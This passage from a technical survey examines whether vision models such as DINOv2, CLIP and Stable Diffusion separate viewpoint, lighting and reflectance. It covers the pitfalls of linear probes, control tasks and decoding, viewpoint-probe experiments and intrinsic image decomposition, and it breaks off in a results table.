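*Extracting Projective Structure from Single Perspective Views of 3D Point Sets* derives view invariants for polyhedra and for symmetric objects, correcting the common misreading that these theorems rule out invariants for every three-dimensional structure. For example, if a person's eyes are 6 centimetres apart and the corners of the mouth are 5 centimetres apart, a distant camera that sees the head turned by 60° records distances of 3 and 2.5. Both distances shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 1.2. Moses and Ullman also point out that the theorem need not apply to a system that only has to distinguish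 a known set of objects, because the chain from A to B runs through C and D and breaks if the system never has to recognise either of them.

### Learning from many images

The photographs used to train a vision model, however many there are, do not in general reveal which variables produced them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. "Disentangled" means roughly "factorized", and "unsupervised" means that training uses images without labels.

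Take r and e, the logarithms of reflectance and illumination, and measure each from its average. Suppose that they vary independently, along identical bell curves. Now define two mixtures:

u = (r + e) / √2 and v = (r − e) / √2.

u and v also vary independently and follow the same bell curves, which is a standard result. The same collection of images can therefore be produced either by drawing r and e at random, or by drawing u and v at random and calculating r and e from them. An embedding with one axis for r and one for e is factorized with respect to the first process and entangled with respect to the second. Since the images are the same, no method that learns from them alone can determine which process produced them.

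Locatello and colleagues show that mixtures like these exist for any two or more independent variables with a smooth enough distribution, including many that don't follow bell curves. Their theorem assumes independence, but they expect a similar result to hold without it.

This limit does not apply to a probe, because its labels specify which variable the researcher means. The theorem does suggest that seeing enough pictures is not sufficient for a model to separate objects from lighting. The training method or the structure of the data must also favour that separation. DINOv2's training, for example, favours it by rewarding matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph.

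Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random starting values and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated models without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that borrowing good settings from another dataset beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time. These were small networks trained mostly on simple synthetic pictures, so the experiments are weak evidence about large modern encoders, although the theorem applies to networks of any size.

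### Why ordinary scenes are easier

All these proofs allow for every possible surface, lamp or process, but the world contains only some of them. The object that looks like a mug under one lamp and a shoe under another is unlikely to appear in a photograph. Walker, Gardner and colleagues (2026) note in *VENI* that the strongest light in outdoor scenes comes from the sun and the sky, which have a limited range of colours. People expect light to come from above, and they judge shape, material and lighting better in natural light than in artificial light.

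Regularities of this kind can make one answer much more likely than another, even when the image alone can't determine which is correct. Suppose that in an open field at noon, 95% of surfaces are in the sun and 5% are in the shade, and that grey and white cards like the earlier pair are equally common. If a pixel has the ambiguous value of 90, a grey card in the sun is 19 times as likely as a white one in the shade. A system that answers "grey" for every such pixel will be right 95% of the time in the field, but wrong 95% of the time in a forest where the proportions of sun and shade are reversed.

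After their impossibility proof, Chen and colleagues looked for measurements that are reliable, though not perfectly so. They studied the direction in which brightness changes fastest at each point of an image. At the edge between black and white paint, for example, this direction runs across the edge under almost any lamp. Using more than 20 million measurements from 1,280 photographs of 20 objects, they confirmed that the direction changes little when the lamp moves, and they used it to build a method for comparing faces.

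Any system that sees only one image must make some errors on contrived surfaces, so these errors do not count against a particular model. Errors in everyday scenes are more informative, because the image and the usual regularities of such scenes are often enough to determine the answer.

### A probe that reads brightness

A probe fitted under a single light, like the one that was wrong about the grey card in the sun, can rely on brightness alone and still score well. Suppose a researcher photographs four matte cards with reflectances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 under a lamp of 100 units, and the model's embedding records only their brightnesses (20, 40, 60 and 80). The fitted probe divides brightness by 100, and its R² is 1. Testing it on new cards under the same lamp doesn't expose the problem, because a card with a reflectance of 0.5 has a brightness of 50 and the probe correctly returns 0.5.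 Held-out cards can reveal that a probe has memorised individual cards, but this probe's rule works for every card under that lamp.

The researcher then switches to a lamp of 200 units. The probe returns 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and R² falls to −5, much worse than guessing the average every time. The probe still puts the cards in the right order, and the correlation between its predictions and the true values is still exactly 1, so a researcher who reported only the correlation would miss the failure.

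Fitting the probe under both lamps prevents it from relying entirely on this shortcut. The 0.4 card under the brighter lamp and the 0.8 card under the dimmer one both have a brightness of 80, so the best linear rule returns 0.52 for each. That rule still has an overall R² of 0.6. If a real model scored 0.6 in this setting, the score would not show that the model had partly separated paint from light, because brightness alone does just as well.

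To guard against this, researchers can fit the same kind of probe to simple image measurements, such as average brightness or an object's size in the picture, and see how much the model's embedding adds. Ding tested a small network that predicted viewing direction from only the measured positions and areas of the two spheres and the geometry of their shadows. It was as accurate as the probes on the eight models, and fell behind most of them only at camera positions outside the probes' coverage. Ding also fitted probes to each model's input, before the first block, and these were several times less accurate. The models' processing therefore made viewing direction easier to read, but on the familiar camera paths a few image measurements predicted it equally well.

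A baseline can reveal a shortcut only if the researcher thinks to measure it. Testing on held-out conditions doesn't require guessing the shortcut in advance, but the shortcut has to fail under those conditions. For example, a probe that relies on brightness would still succeed under a new lamp with a different colour but the same brightness.

A failure under a new lamp doesn't prove that the embedding lacks the property, either. The earlier embedding (r + e, e), for example, contains enough information to recover r. But if the lamp never changes during fitting, e is constant, so the probe can predict r perfectly from the first number without learning to subtract the second. It will then fail under a new lamp. Refitting it under two lamps and testing it under a third would distinguish this embedding from one that contains only brightness.

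### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also memorise which label goes with which input, and its score then reflects what the probe has learned more than what the model has. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this in language models. Suppose the real task is to identify a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary receives a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. No model could have learned these pairings from text, so a probe that does well on them must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

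Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech, meaning that their accuracy fell further when the labels were random. Researchers still compare accuracy on real and randomised labels, though they sometimes randomise them differently. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested whether probes could read from small sequence models whether a count was odd or even. The probes were right at least 99.97% of the time with the real labels and about 50% of the time, which is chance level, when the labels were shuffled between sequences.

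The control task differs from the real task in more than having random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the word "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control task always gives it the same label, so a probe can solve the control task by looking up words and ignoring their context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where this difference seems to matter. Its method, which prompts a language model for the answer, scored 94.28% on parts of speech and 74.48% on the control task. Measured by selectivity, the gap between those two scores, it looked like the worst probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The control score is probably high because the model identifies words very well, and knowing the word is enough to look up its random label.

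Another option is to measure how compactly the labels can be encoded using the embedding, which penalises a probe that needs to be large or needs a lot of training data to reach its score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues that this gives stable results without the careful tuning that selectivity requires.

For vision, a researcher could give each card a random "reflectance" and keep it fixed across photographs. But this control task wouldn't reveal that the probe was reading brightness instead of reflectance. If the cards with brightnesses of 20, 40, 60 and 80 receive the labels 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, no straight line does better than guessing the average, so R² is 0. The probe scored 1 on the real labels, which makes it as selective as a probe can be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, says high selectivity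 indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. The lamp example suggests a weaker conclusion. High selectivity is good evidence that the information came from the embedding, but it doesn't show whether that information was about reflectance or something that varied with it.

### From decoding to representation

Even if a probe works for new objects and new lamps, beats the baselines, and can't learn random labels, that may not be enough to show that the model represents reflectance. Neuroscientists have faced the same problem for longer, because they use similar predictors, called decoders, to infer what a person is looking at from patterns of brain activity.

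Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this step the "decoder's dictum", the principle that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that the dictum is false. On their definition, a representation is an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of the information it carries. Decoding can show that a state carries information without showing that it has such a function. If a network's third layer contained a number that tracked reflectance exactly, and its fourth layer gave that number a weight of zero, a probe on the third layer would succeed even though the network did not use the number.

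Ritchie and colleagues add that researchers often don't know which information a decoder relies on. For example, small columns of cells in the primary visual cortex respond to lines of particular orientations. Decoders can identify from a brain scan which orientation a person is seeing, even though the scan is too coarse to resolve the columns. The decoder may be using slight irregularities in how the scan samples the columns, a large-scale bias in how the cortex maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus.

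Most cells in brain area MT+ respond to the direction of motion, and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do, yet decoders read direction better from the primary visual cortex. If successful decoding were a good guide to representation, decoders should read direction better from MT+. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a related simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The decoder succeeded because the two systems map onto each other in a regular way, so its success did not show which system was in use.

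Some scientists do hold the dictum that Ritchie and colleagues criticize. The paper quotes neuroscientists who define decoding as reading out representational content. Many scientists treat decoding only as a first step, however, and Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge studies that use it just to find out where or when processing happens.

A better reply is that a linear decoder computes a weighted sum, which is roughly what a downstream neuron could compute, so whatever the decoder can read is available to the rest of the brain. The reply is even stronger for artificial networks, where the next layer begins by computing weighted sums of the same numbers. Researchers can also record every activation exactly, so they don't have to worry that a coarse scanner introduced the pattern they found. Still, the reply shows only that the next layer could use the information, and in the example with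 a weight of zero, it doesn't.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that neither a decoder's high accuracy nor its success in predicting what a system does is enough to show that the system uses the decoded property. The lamp example supports them. The brightness probe had a perfect score under its first lamp. If the model sorted cards into "light" and "dark" by true reflectance, the probe would have predicted its answers perfectly too, because brightness and reflectance rise together under one lamp. To find out which of the two the model uses, a researcher has to change the lamp, so that brightness no longer depends on reflectance alone, or edit the activations and see whether the answers change.

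Under a weaker definition, anything that carries information about reflectance represents it. Successful decoding then does establish representation, but "representation" no longer implies anything about what the model does. Even the average brightness of a photograph would represent reflectance whenever the lighting stayed the same. For claims about how a model works, a definition that also requires the model to use the information seems more helpful.

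### A decoded viewpoint and an experience

Suppose a researcher also shows that the probe decodes a coin's slant and that the model uses this information. The researcher might seem to have found the coin's appearance inside the model, the elliptical look that philosophers have argued about since Russell.

Slant alone doesn't determine how an object looks, since at 60° a circle projects an ellipse and a square projects a rectangle. The projected shape comes closest to an appearance, and Noë locates it outside the mind. A model that represented this shape would have information about how the coin looks from the camera's position. That is different from the coin looking some way *to* the model, just as a surveyor can calculate a tower's outline from a hill without ever seeing it from there.

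If, as Peacocke holds, the elliptical look of a tilted coin is a sensory quality of experience, a successful viewpoint probe falls even further short of showing that a model has it. The labels used to fit the probe are angles, which a sensor can supply. A phone's tilt sensor accurately measures the camera's orientation, and the phone uses that measurement to turn the picture the right way up, but few people would infer that the phone has a visual experience. So representing orientation and using that representation are not enough for visual experience. The human case suggests the same, if Henke and Weksler are right that an unconscious representation of a coin's outline can steer a person's attention.

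None of this is evidence that vision models lack experiences. A viewpoint probe measures how well a weighted sum of activations matches a camera angle, and models with and without experiences could get the same score.

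## Probes for viewpoint

When a camera moves around two balls on a floor, their positions in the image usually change. The balls look far apart from the side and almost overlap when the camera is in line with them. A probe could predict the camera's direction from this shift alone, so its success would be weak evidence that the model represents the viewpoint. Ding removed this cue by rendering scenes in which each ball stays at the same position in the image as the camera moves.

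### Two spheres at fixed pixels

Each scene contains a red sphere and a blue sphere of equal size on a checkered floor, under a lamp that casts shadows. For every camera position, the rendering program calculates the focal length and camera orientation that put the centres of the spheres on the same two pixels. The spheres' apparent sizes, their shading, the shadows and the look of the floor still change. Each image's label is its viewing direction, the horizontal angle between the camera's line of sight and a line perpendicular to the one joining the spheres.

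The probe receives two embeddings, one per sphere, rather than one for the whole image. Each is the average over the patches in a small square at the sphere's centre. The square never reaches the sphere's edge, so it contains no floor. But patches exchange information inside the network, so their embeddings can still reflect the rest of the image.

The training cameras follow six circles that, seen from above, pass through both spheres. The new test cameras follow four ellipses around the pair. The circles reach the far side of the pair only at close range, so parts of each ellipse are far from any training camera. Ding divides the distance from each test camera to the nearest training camera by the distance between the spheres. A view counts as within coverage if the result is below 0.25 and outside if it is 0.5 or more. Of the 448 test views, 200 are within coverage and 203 are outside.

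The table gives the average error in degrees for new scenes. Guessing would give 90. The last column is for a second probe, described below.

| Model or baseline | Familiar paths | Outside coverage | R² of shared plane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixArt-α | 4.6 | 6.5 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.9 | 22.3 | 0.87 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 0.69 |
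| MAE | 2.4 | 6.2 | 0.53 |
| CLIP | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.54 |
| SigLIP | 3.0 | 7.5 | 0.41 |
| Small network on measured spheres and shadows | 3.6 | 63.4 | |
| Linear rule on measured spheres | 11.1 | 101.6 | |

Outside coverage, the small network's error rises to 63°, well above that of any model. The linear rule also fails there, doing worse than guessing, so its answers tend to point the opposite way. The network's flexibility therefore can't be the whole reason for its failure. The models' embeddings seem either to contain something about direction that these measurements miss, or to contain the same information in a form that a linear rule can apply outside coverage.

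Only the probe is extrapolating here. The models' millions of training images may have included similar viewpoints. *AnyViewDex* (2026), a robotics paper, describes a harder case, in which the system itself was trained only on camera views from within a cone of directions. A linear probe's average error in locating objects was 4.7 centimetres inside the cone and about 14.3 centimetres outside it.

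An untrained copy of each model would be a useful baseline for Ding's probes. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that linear probes on DINOv3 recovered the positions of people and animals in rendered scenes with an R² of 0.88. A tuned probe on the same network with random weights still reached 0.66. Position in a picture is easier to recover than viewing direction, but the result suggests that some of what a probe recovers can come from the network's architecture.

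### One plane for every scene

A probe of the usual kind predicts the viewing direction from the embedding. Ding's second probe works the other way round and predicts the embedding from the viewing direction. The first step is to subtract one sphere's average from the other's. The second is to subtract, for each camera path in each scene, the mean over that path. This removes whatever stays constant along the path, such as the effect of the spheres' size, and leaves the part that changes with the view. The fitting then looks for two vectors **w₁** and **w₂** such that

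change in embedding ≈ cos α × **w₁** + sin α × **w₂**,

where α is the viewing direction. The predicted change is **w₁** at 0°, **w₂** at 90° and −**w₁** at 180°, so as α goes through a full turn the prediction traces a loop in the plane that contains the two vectors. All scenes have to share the same **w₁** and **w₂**. Here R² measures how well the loop fits the embeddings of new scenes.

Fitting one shared plane is a stricter test than decoding. Suppose a model stored (cos α, sin α) in its first two numbers for half of all scenes and in the next two for the other half, leaving the unused pair at zero. A decoder could recover α perfectly by adding the first number to the third and the second to the fourth. The best shared plane predicts half of (cos α, sin α) in each pair, so its R² is only 0.5.

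The two measures also diverge in real models other than Stable Diffusion 3 and SigLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MAE have the most accurate decoders on familiar paths, but their planes explain only about half of the variation. A strong plane is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for decoding that extrapolates.

In PixArt-α, the plane appears suddenly, with R² rising from 0.42 after the fifth block to 0.71 after the sixth. Changing the text prompt makes almost no difference. Diffusion models receive images with added noise, and the high R² depends partly on Ding's use of the same noise for every view of a scene. Fresh noise for each view lowers R² to 0.34. With shuffled labels, R² is zero.

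Ding calls the plane relational because a plane for one sphere's embedding alone explains only 5% of the variation. But the preprint also reports that the plane explains 47% when the two spheres' embeddings are placed side by side instead of subtracted. The 47% should be a weighted average of the figures for the single spheres, so it is hard to reconcile with the 5%. Subtraction does raise the figure from 47% to 71%, but the 5% probably measures something else or is a mistake.

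We should expect to find some plane within a single scene, because an embedding that changes smoothly as the camera circles and returns to where it started will usually have a part that follows the cosine and sine of the angle. The surprising result, as Ding points out, is that one plane works for new scenes with different sizes and spacings. This doesn't show that a model represents an abstract angle, because an image cue that changes with direction in the same way in every scene would also produce a shared plane. The relative sizes of the two spheres might be such a cue.

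### New lights, colours and shapes

If PixArt-α represents viewpoint separately from lighting and object properties, its viewpoint plane should stay the same when those factors change. Ding rendered new images from the same camera positions, varying one factor at a time, then fitted a plane to each set and compared it with the plane for the original spheres. The overlap between two planes is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are completely at right angles. It was 0.98 when the floor varied and 0.90 when the lamp moved.

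When sphere colours varied, the overlap was only 0.48, but Ding counts the plane as stable because the original plane explained 51% of the variation in the recoloured scenes, almost as much as their own plane did (52%). Both results would make sense if changing the colours preserved the direction that carries most of the variation and changed only the plane's other direction, since planes that share exactly one direction have an overlap of 0.5.

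Shape matters more. The planes for cylinders and cubes explain about a third of the variation, and their overlap with the sphere plane is between 0.64 and 0.69.

Ding also fitted new decoders to each set of scenes. These are the average errors in degrees for PixArt-α and DINOv2:

| Scenes | PixArt-α, within coverage | PixArt-α, outside | DINOv2, within coverage | DINOv2, outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
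| Original spheres | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Varied light | 6.1 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Varied sphere colours | 9.8 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Varied floor | 9.7 | 39.8 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| Cubes at varying angles to the pair | 4.1 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 31.7 |
| Cubes lined up with the pair | 3.5 | 34.3 | 2.3 | 69.5 |
| Cylinders | 3.0 | 67.8 | 1.2 | 54.6 |
| Shapes, colours, floor and light all varied | 17.1 | 58.5 | 6.5 | 34.3 |
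| Scanned household objects | 22.7 | 94.4 | 10.4 | 47.5 |

DINOv2's error within coverage is lowest for cylinders, at 1.2°, but its error for cylinders outside coverage is among its highest. Ding attributes this to the cylinder's top, which becomes more visible as the camera looks down more steeply. On the training paths, the visible part of the top changes in step with the viewing direction, so a probe can rely on it. Outside coverage, the same amount of visible top corresponds to a different direction, which misleads the probe. The faces of a cube lined up with the pair provide a similar shortcut. When the cubes' angle to the pair varies from scene to scene, this shortcut mostly disappears, and PixArt-α's error outside coverage falls from 34° to 10°.

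This is the same kind of failure as when the probe read brightness instead of reflectance. Its exact cause is hard to identify, though, because every camera outside coverage also has a height angle that the probe was not trained on near that viewing direction. Determining whether the horizontal position or the height causes the failure would require varying one at a time.

### Scanned household objects

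The scenes in the last row of the table are the closest to ordinary photographs. Ding replaced the spheres with pairs of randomly rotated, scanned household objects on textured floors, in lighting recorded from real places. No model has a shared plane for these scenes. The highest R² is 0.14, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the other models are below 0.1.

Each pair of objects still has its own plane. In PixArt-α, a plane fitted to one pair explains about a quarter of the variation on a new path around that pair. Decoders for a single pair are accurate to about 3° within coverage, but their errors outside it are 84° for PixArt-α and 70° for DINOv2. The directions that encode viewpoint therefore seem to depend on which objects are in view, which would not happen in a model that had fully factorized viewpoint and objects.

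Decoding does not require a shared plane, however. Decoders fitted across all pairs had errors of about 7° within coverage and 14° outside it for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 12° and 22° for MAE. For PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3, errors outside coverage were worse than guessing. These two are diffusion transformers, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an older architecture, but the models also differ in training data and size, so architecture may not explain the difference.

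Some of the failures may come from the procedure. Averaging over a square 24 pixels wide instead of 8 cut DINOv2's error outside coverage from 48° to 28°, although a larger square can include some background. The number of scenes could also matter, since the probe has only 33 pairs of objects from which to learn to ignore appearance. In the rendered scenes where everything varied, quadrupling the training scenes cut PixArt-α's error from 21° to 11° on familiar paths. The error fell only from 36° to 32° on the ellipses, so adding more objects seen from the same cameras doesn't make up for missing cameras.

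Ding acknowledges that nearly all the evidence comes from simple synthetic scenes and suggests repeating the coverage test on real photographs. The test set is also small, with eight scenes per condition.

### Views where a small turn changes a lot

A model can encode viewpoint in an orderly way on average and still respond erratically at particular angles. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for such angles in nine frozen models. They used renders of 8,200 household products, each turned in steps of 5°, and real videos that people filmed while walking round everyday objects.

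Their instability score for a view is the average distance between its embedding and the embeddings of neighbouring views. They label the highest 3% of scores for each model as unstable. Because each model has its own cut-off, the number of unstable views can't show which model is most stable, but readers can still compare where the unstable views fall and how much they reduce performance.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues distinguish two types of unstable view. In an accidental view, the camera lines up with the object in a way that hides its structure, as when a painting is seen edge-on. Other unstable views are just unusual. A mattress seen from the front can resemble a closed laptop, and laptops in that position are probably more common in training images. To separate the types, the researchers sorted each model's unstable embeddings into two clusters and called the tighter one accidental.

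The models agreed moderately about which views were accidental and much less about which were unusual. The average intersection over union between two models' sets of views was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unusual ones. This fits the idea that accidental views depend on the object and the camera, while a model's training determines which other views it handles badly. Unusual views would then be a perceiver-relative effect.

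The sorting matched a human annotator's judgements of which views were accidental only 78% of the time, or 90% when every unstable view counted as accidental. So the "unusual" cluster evidently contained many accidental views, and some of the disagreement between models may come from the sorting rather than their training.

Unstable views greatly reduce accuracy on tasks that use the embeddings. When CLIP classified the products without further training, the right category was among its top five predictions for 69% of stable views, 43% of unusual ones and 3% of accidental ones. On the videos, its top prediction was right for 79%, 68% and 48% respectively. Trained linear classifiers lost less accuracy, but the drop was still large. On the product renders, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 95% for stable views to 76% for unusual ones and 72% for accidental ones.

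The effects also appear in systems built on these encoders. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's embeddings to answer questions about images, described a dresser seen from an accidental view as a book and a mattress seen from an unusual view as a computer. A program that uses DINOv2 to reconstruct 3D shapes from a single image produced collapsed or distorted objects.

Failures on accidental views are weak evidence that a model mixes object and viewpoint, because the image may not contain enough information to recognise the object. The unusual views are more informative, because people can often identify the object in them. But in the videos, the unstable frames also included blurred and partly hidden objects, so not all of the loss comes from the camera's direction.

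### Matching the same point across views

Decoding a viewpoint and recognising the same part of an object from another viewpoint are different abilities. In 2024, El Banani and colleagues tested recognition across viewpoints without training a probe. For each patch on an object in one photograph, they found the patch with the most similar embedding in another photograph of the same object. They kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches and counted how many fell close to the right point on the object's surface.

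The table shows the percentage of correct matches at each model's best layer overall, according to how far the view had turned:

| Model | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 (large) | 92.2 | 72.3 | 48.9 | 35.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| MAE (base) | 76.9 | 43.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| CLIP (base) | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |

Stable Diffusion nearly matches DINOv2 for small turns but falls to about a third of its score for the largest. An earlier layer of DINOv2 is slightly more accurate than the later one for small turns (95.3%) but gets only 18.5% right for the largest.

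MAE does poorly here, although Ding got the best decoding of viewpoint outside coverage from its embeddings. The two results are compatible because a decoder can still recover the camera's direction from embeddings that fail at matching. If a turn of the camera changed every patch's embedding in the same way, the right patch could remain the closest match. Matching fails when the turn changes the embeddings in different ways, or by more than the parts of the object differ from one another.

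After a large turn, Stable Diffusion's features often matched a chair leg to the wrong leg, but rarely to a different kind of part. El Banani and colleagues think that the features combine the kind of part with its position in the picture, so the leg on the right in one photograph might be matched to the leg on the right in the other. If so, the features entangle a property of the object with one that depends on the camera. Performance on the depth and surface-orientation tests poorly predicted performance on large turns.

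### Newer encoders and training on several views

Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3, a newer encoder, matched 64.4% of points correctly on the same collection of objects, 4.3 percentage points more than DINOv2. The overall score doesn't show whether the gain came from small or large changes in viewpoint.

In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) store patch embeddings from photographs of real objects taken at some angles, then use them to outline objects in views from other angles. They label each stored patch with the category of object it shows, and give each patch in a new view the category of the most similar stored patches. In the easiest setting, the stored views are 30° apart and the test views lie between them. In the hardest, all the stored views are from around 0° and the test views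 go up to 90°.

The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, and 1 is perfect. DINOv3 scored 0.81 in the easiest setting and 0.77 in the hardest. DINOv2 went from 0.76 to 0.73 and CLIP from 0.76 to 0.70. TIPS, another image-text encoder, fell from 0.67 to 0.46. For all seven models that Lilova and colleagues tested, the score fell most with the first small turns and less with later ones.

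CLIP does much better here than in the matching test, probably because the task is easier. A patch on a sofa's left arm only has to resemble some stored patch of a sofa, whereas matching requires finding the same point on the same arm. So the high scores suggest that an object's category stays readable as the camera moves, but they don't show that its individual parts do.

Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025) train for consistency directly. In *Multi-View Foundation Models*, they note that current encoders process each photograph separately and often represent the same physical point differently in each. They add layers to DINOv2 that let patches from several photographs exchange information, and train the model to give matching points similar embeddings. They report that matching improved but image classification accuracy fell from 62.5% to 58.0%. FiT3D and SnD, two earlier methods that adapt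 DINOv2 but still process images one at a time, lowered it to 48.7% and 56.3% respectively.

The adapted model can use several views to resolve ambiguities about an object's shape that a single view leaves. No single-image encoder can do this, so the improvement doesn't show that DINOv2 had already separated object from viewpoint.

In *DINOcular*, Almukhamedov, Azirar and Blum (2026) supply a depth map with each photograph and reward the model for producing similar embeddings for the same point seen from two sides. With the same architecture and images, adding this reward raised correct matches from 15.6% to 25.3% for viewpoint changes of 90° to 120°, and from 4.9% to 13.2% for changes of 60° or more in indoor scenes.

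When Almukhamedov and colleagues trained with only the multi-view reward, matches for the largest turns fell from 25.3% to 20.0%, and the score for labelling the parts of indoor scenes dropped from 38.6 to 28.5. Both match rates are below the 35.0% that the large DINOv2 model achieved in 2024 without depth maps or any multi-view reward. DINOv2 had far more training images, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two methods, but it suggests that large-scale training on single images can produce a good deal of consistency across views.

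## Probes for lighting and surface colour

Moving the camera shifts the parts of an object in the image, while changing the light alters only their brightness and colour. Brightness and colour also depend on the surface, as with the grey and white cards. Computer vision researchers have worked on separating surface from light since the 1970s, and people who look for reflectance inside pretrained models have borrowed many of their methods.

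### Splitting a picture into albedo and shading

Intrinsic image decomposition turns one photograph into two images of the same size. The albedo map gives the reflectance of the surface at each pixel, and the shading map gives the contribution of the light. In the basic version, which Barrow and Tenenbaum proposed in 1978,

image = albedo × shading.

Shading depends on the slope of the surface as well as the strength of the lamp, so a plain white ball has the same albedo all over, but its shading map has a bright side and a dark side. Corbi, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Albedo Estimation via Latent Bridge Matching* that infinitely many pairs of albedo and shading maps fit any given photograph.

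One early rule for separating albedo (reflectance) from shading attributes sudden changes in brightness to albedo and gradual ones to shading. Suppose a wall with an albedo of 0.8 receives 100 units of light in the sun and 40 in a sharp-edged shadow, so the camera receives 80 and 32. The rule attributes the sudden drop to a change of paint and gives the shaded part an albedo of 0.32. Researchers call this "baking" the shadow into the albedo. Most current methods instead learn the split from examples, usually rendered scenes.

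Scoring a method requires the true albedo or something close to it. For the MIT Intrinsic Images dataset, researchers photographed 20 objects under 11 lamps and spray-painted the objects grey to isolate the shading. For ordinary rooms, the Intrinsic Images in the Wild dataset has 5,230 photographs with nearly a million human judgements of whether two points have the same reflectance and, if not, which is darker. The usual score is the weighted share of these judgements that a method's albedo map contradicts. At a threshold of 10%, two points count as different only if their predicted reflectances differ by more than 10%. Among the methods that Corbi and colleagues compare, the best scores 12.9%, their own 17.9%, and the worst 34.7%.

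This score misses some colour errors. If a method leaves a lamp's orange tint on a whole wall, any two points on the wall still match. Another common check multiplies the albedo and shading maps and compares the result with the photograph, but a method could pass perfectly by returning the photograph as the albedo and a shading of 1 everywhere.

Rankings also depend on how error is measured. On the MIT photographs, Corbi and colleagues' method has a lower error than an older one, PIE-Net, within small windows (0.0030 against 0.0136), but a higher error over whole images (0.0076 against 0.0028). Measuring within small windows makes overall brightness matter less.

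### Albedo maps from StyleGAN

In 2023, researchers tried to get these maps from a model that had never seen one. StyleGAN is an image generator that predates the diffusion models and draws a picture from a list of numbers called a latent code. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, used a copy that others had trained on indoor scenes. If the generator G draws a room from the code **w**, they found an offset **d** such that

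G(**w**) = the room, and G(**w** + **d**) ≈ the albedo map of that room.

The same **d** works for every room. To find it, they generated about 2,000 rooms, ran an existing albedo predictor on each, and adjusted **d** until the generator's output matched the predictor's, keeping the generator's weights fixed. Other offsets produced shading, depth, surface orientation and object outlines. As a control, they looked for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of the image and didn't find one, so the generator can't perform every transformation this way.

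Generated rooms have no ground-truth depth or albedo, so Bhattad and colleagues measured agreement with the predictors that had guided the search. StyleGAN's depth maps had an error of 0.102, compared with 0.124 to 0.139 for four other depth predictors. This comparison is biased towards StyleGAN because its offset was fitted to match the reference predictor, and the other predictors were not. StyleGAN's surface orientations had an error of 0.083, compared with about 0.050 for three other predictors.

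The paper gives no error figures for albedo and shading. It includes pictures of what remains after subtracting albedo × shading from the generated room, and the remainders are visibly smaller than those of the predictor that guided the search. This is interesting because the two offsets were searched for separately. But this is the same multiplication check as before, and it can't show whether a shadow ended up in the right map.

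The same offset makes the generator draw albedo whether a room's walls are red or white, so it doesn't locate the part of the latent code that makes the walls red. Separate offsets for albedo and shading also don't show that the code represents a room's paint and its lighting separately, since the generator's later layers may do the separating.

Bhattad and colleagues tested whether estimates of surface properties change with the lighting. They used a separate method to relight rooms generated by StyleGAN, producing 214 scenes under 16 lighting conditions each. The relighting was supposed to leave shapes unchanged, but the surface orientations from conventional predictors changed by 8° on average. Those from StyleGAN changed less. They report a similar trend for albedo but give no measurements. The method works only on rooms that StyleGAN generates, because converting a real photograph into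 a latent code was too unreliable.

### Questions about pairs of regions

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, probed frozen models on real photographs. Each question was about two regions of the same photograph, such as whether one object rests on the other. They averaged the embedding over each region and gave a linear classifier the difference between the two averages. When the order of the regions didn't matter, they used absolute differences. They fitted each classifier on 400 photographs and chose the best layer using 100 more.

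The table gives the chance, in per cent, that the classifier scores a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair. Guessing gives 50. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, DINOv1 is the predecessor of DINOv2, and VQGAN is an older image generator.

| Question | DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion | OpenCLIP | DINOv1 | VQGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which region is further away? | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 91.8 |
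| Is this the object's shadow? | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 89.0 |
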